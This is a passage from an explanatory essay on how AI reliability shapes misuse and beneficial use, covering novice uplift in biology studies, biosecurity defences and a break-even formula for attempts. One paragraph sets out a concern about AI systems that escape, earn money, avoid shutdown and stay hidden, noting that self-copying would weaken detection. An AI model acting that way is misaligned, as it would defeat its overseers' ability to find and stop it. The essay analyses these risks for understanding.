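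AI helps beginners much more with computer work than with physical work. *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, 2026) reports that novices with AI were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet. In UK AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, non-experts with AI had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible laboratory plan. Transformer's *AI is making dangerous lab work accessible to novices, UK’s AISI finds* describes them as almost five times as likely to succeed, but odds are not probabilities. If 20% of the internet group had succeeded, 4.7 times the odds would mean 54% of the AI group, or 2.7 times as many. *Artificial intelligence and biosecurity* (2026), a review of such studies, also suggests that AI may help far more with digital analysis than with physical work.

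The difference may shrink. *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?* (Rodriguez, Mak and Admans, 2026) reanalysed the trial by Hong and colleagues and found that both wrong advice from the AI and a lack of practical skill had held participants back. Models from 2026 no longer make several of the AI's mistakes. *The Myth of the "Tacit Knowledge" Barrier* (Jia, Bostock and Mak, 2026) argues that inexperience is a weak barrier. Transformer quotes an internal AISI finding that novices can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with help from AI. None of this shows how much current models would help novices in a full trial, but the 2025 result offers little lasting reassurance.

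Defences that limit the number of attempts, such as screening orders for materials, remain useful even if AI advice becomes reliable. Governments can also prepare for a successful attack. In October 2026 the British government announced a laboratory that will use AI to make the country more resilient to biological threats, with up to £300 million in public funding and company commitments (Cabinet Office, *Introducing the AI Biosecurity Lab*, 2026).

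Cotra also worries about AI systems that could survive on their own, make money and avoid being shut down. Such a system might escape on one lucky attempt, but it would then have to stay hidden reliably. With a 1% chance of detection each day, it would have only a 16% chance of going undetected for six months. This need for reliability would offer less protection if the system could make many copies of itself, because only one would have to remain hidden.

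### Useful work that tolerates mistakes

Failures also do little harm in many beneficial uses, because someone can check the output before relying on it. An AI that produces one correct proof in 1,000 attempts is useful if a computer can discard the other 999. A drug company can test many AI-designed molecules in the laboratory and drop those that don't work, long before any patient takes one. A program that scans software for flaws can be useful even if nine in ten of its warnings are wrong. If each warning takes an hour to check, finding a real flaw takes ten hours on average, which may be worthwhile for important software.

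Checking can be slow. Hall's *Why AI is speeding up scientific research but not lab experiments* describes a September 2026 report that found researchers used AI heavily but got less help from it in the laboratory. Physical work therefore slows both drug discovery and the misuse of biology.

The same calculation applies to helpful and harmful uses. Suppose a success is worth V to whoever makes the attempt, and a failure costs that person or company F. The attempt pays on average if its chance of success is greater than

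F / (V + F)

The amounts below are only illustrations:

| Attempt | Value of success | Cost of failure | Success rate needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing email | $1,000 | 1 cent | 0.001% |
| Laboratory test of a possible drug | $1 million | $1,000 | 0.1% |
| Crime with a high risk of prison | $1 million | $1 million | 50% |
| Robotaxi trip, if a failure kills someone | $20 | $10 million | 99.9998% |

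How reliable an AI must be depends on the consequences of failure, not on the user's intention, but intention does affect who bears those consequences. A robotaxi company has to answer for the people its cars injure, while a criminal can ignore the damage that a failed attack does to others. Better detection reduces this advantage by making a failed attack more likely to get the criminal caught.
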